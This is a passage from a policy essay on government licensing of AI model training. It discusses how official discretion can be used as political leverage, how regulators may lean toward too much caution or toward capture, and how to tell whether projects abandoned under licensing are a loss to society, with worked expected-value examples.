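Discretion makes decisions harder to predict, as Anthropic found in June with the order against Fable 5. LawAI described the order as "a de facto licensing regime" that the White House had introduced abruptly, and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework.

Officials can also use a licence to get something unrelated to safety. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission suggested revoking the licences of television stations that carried the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's programme. Nexstar, a broadcaster that needed the commission's approval for a $6 billion merger, dropped it, according to Tech Policy Press' *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). An AI developer waiting for a training licence might stop criticising the government or change how its models answer political questions. Figures on refused applications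 or abandoned runs wouldn't show this pressure.

One safeguard in Anthropic's framework would require officials to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. Written reasons for decisions would help courts enforce this, because a judge could compare how officials had treated two companies. This would be harder if only a few companies applied.

Even honest officials may be too cautious. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, journalists and members of Congress will ask why, but if they refuse one that would have led to a new medicine, the patients it would have helped will probably never know. Suppose an official gives full weight to expected harms but only a quarter of the proper weight to expected benefits. This official would refuse a model with $5 billion in expected benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, even though the public could expect to gain $3 billion.

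Officials may also be biased towards approval if they depend on developers for information or hope to work for them later, or if their government badly wants to stay ahead of China. Published criteria reduce the room for bias in either direction, although an influential company can try to get the criteria written in its favour.

### When an abandoned project is a loss

An abandoned project is a loss to society only if its expected benefits would have exceeded its expected harms. The developer's profit is a poor guide to this, because customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it, and people who never used it may suffer if something goes wrong.

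Suppose a model would earn its developer a profit of $1 billion and benefit other people by $2 billion, but has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society loses $1 billion if the developer abandons the project. If the chance of that harm is 5 percent, the expected harm is $5 billion and society gains $2 billion if the developer abandons the project, even though investment falls by the same amount as in the first case.

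A fall in investment after licensing began wouldn't by itself show that the licence had failed. Some of the profit a developer lost might have come from taking its rivals' customers, and its chips might be almost as useful elsewhere. To judge the licence, we would need to know which projects had stopped and how dangerous they would have been. As with abandoned drugs, nobody can observe this directly.

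Approval risk could still stop the wrong projects. In the example at the start of this section, the late decision ended only the less profitable project. If the most capable models are both the most profitable and the most dangerous, an unpredictable licence could mainly discourage developers from training safer ones.
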